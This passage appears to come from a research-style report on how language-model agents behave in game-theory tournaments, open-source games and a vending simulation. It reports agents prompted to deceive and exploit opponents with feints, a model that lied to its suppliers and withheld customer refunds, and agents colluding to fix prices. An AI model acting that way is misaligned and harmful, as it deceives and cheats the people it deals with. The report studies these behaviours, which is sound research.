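When agents made no mistakes, aggressive ones did badly because the cooperative strategies retaliated. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other but cooperated with aggressive ones only 2.6% of the time. Paired with each other, they each earned 3.0 a round, but when one met an aggressive strategy, both sides earned about 1.1. Even if eight of the 12 agents were aggressive, a cooperative agent would average about 1.58 a round and an aggressive one 1.04. Aggressive agents still took over in 22% of these runs, which shows how much luck matters in a population this small.

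Mistakes removed most of this advantage, probably because they set off retaliation between cooperators, as they do between tit-for-tat players. When agents could make mistakes and most of them started out aggressive, aggressive agents took over almost as often as they would have by chance.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The results in the table come from prompts that used the language of game theory. When the prompt instead described a situation such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive agents, starting as the majority, took over in 65% of runs without mistakes, compared with 24% under the game theory prompts. With mistakes, they took over in 77% of runs, above the 67% expected from chance, so selection favoured them. Having Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticise and rewrite its first drafts also raised the share of runs its aggressive agents won, from 12% to 59%.

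Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with which company made the model. But these changes in wording affected the results more than the choice of model did in the same condition, where results ranged from 12% to 36% across models. The models also wrote aggressive strategies because the prompt asked for them, so the experiment measures how well they can design aggression more than how often they would choose it.

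Other experiments rank the companies differently. Vallinder and Hughes, cited by Zúñiga Bolívar, used a donation game with reputations and found Claude the most cooperative and GPT the least. But GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models. Willis and colleagues later studied hundreds of agents that copied successful strategies and found that newer models led to worse outcomes. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to how its next model will behave in a different game.

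### When agents can read each other's programs

Each player in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma must guess what the other will do. In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before choosing a move. This can make cooperation stable even in a single round. Suppose two players of the donation game submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each earns 2. A player who switches to a program that always defects earns 0, because the other program detects the difference and defects too.

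Such a program is fragile, since an extra blank line could make two cooperative programs look different. A more flexible program has to work out what unfamiliar code will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can do this, using 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every informative name with a random string.

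Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They gave the agents one of three goals: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps. In each of ten stages, an agent could study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one.

The agents played two games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. Each player has a colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of that colour. In the usual version, any coin earns its taker 1 point, so taking the other player's coins is extractive.

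The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outperform the agents they played against in either game. The cooperative agents defended themselves without deception, writing many countermeasures and often imitating their opponents' code. With ten runs per pairing and one underlying model, a small advantage for deception could have gone unnoticed.

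### Who can hit back

Exploitation was less successful where the victim could respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is cheated can stop cooperating in the next round, and in an open-source game, a program may detect the cheating before it happens. In the vending simulation, a supplier who believes a false quote or a customer whose refund never comes seems to have no similar recourse.

When agents fix prices, they cooperate with each other and their customers pay for it. A model that is good at restoring trust after a defection might also be good at repairing a cartel. The prisoner's dilemma tournaments count only the players' payoffs, so they don't show whether cooperation harms anyone else. Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices but lied to its suppliers, so good conduct towards rivals doesn't guarantee good conduct towards others.

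How agents behave also depends on their instructions and on the model used. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), small differences in the wording of instructions changed prices greatly. In the race game, different models made unsafe choices at very different rates under the same rules.

Researchers could separate the effects of incentives and habits by giving the vending machine's customers a memory, so that refusing refunds reduced later sales. If the agents then started paying refunds, the lack of consequences would explain much of their earlier behaviour. If they kept refusing even though it lost them money, the habit would probably have come from their training.
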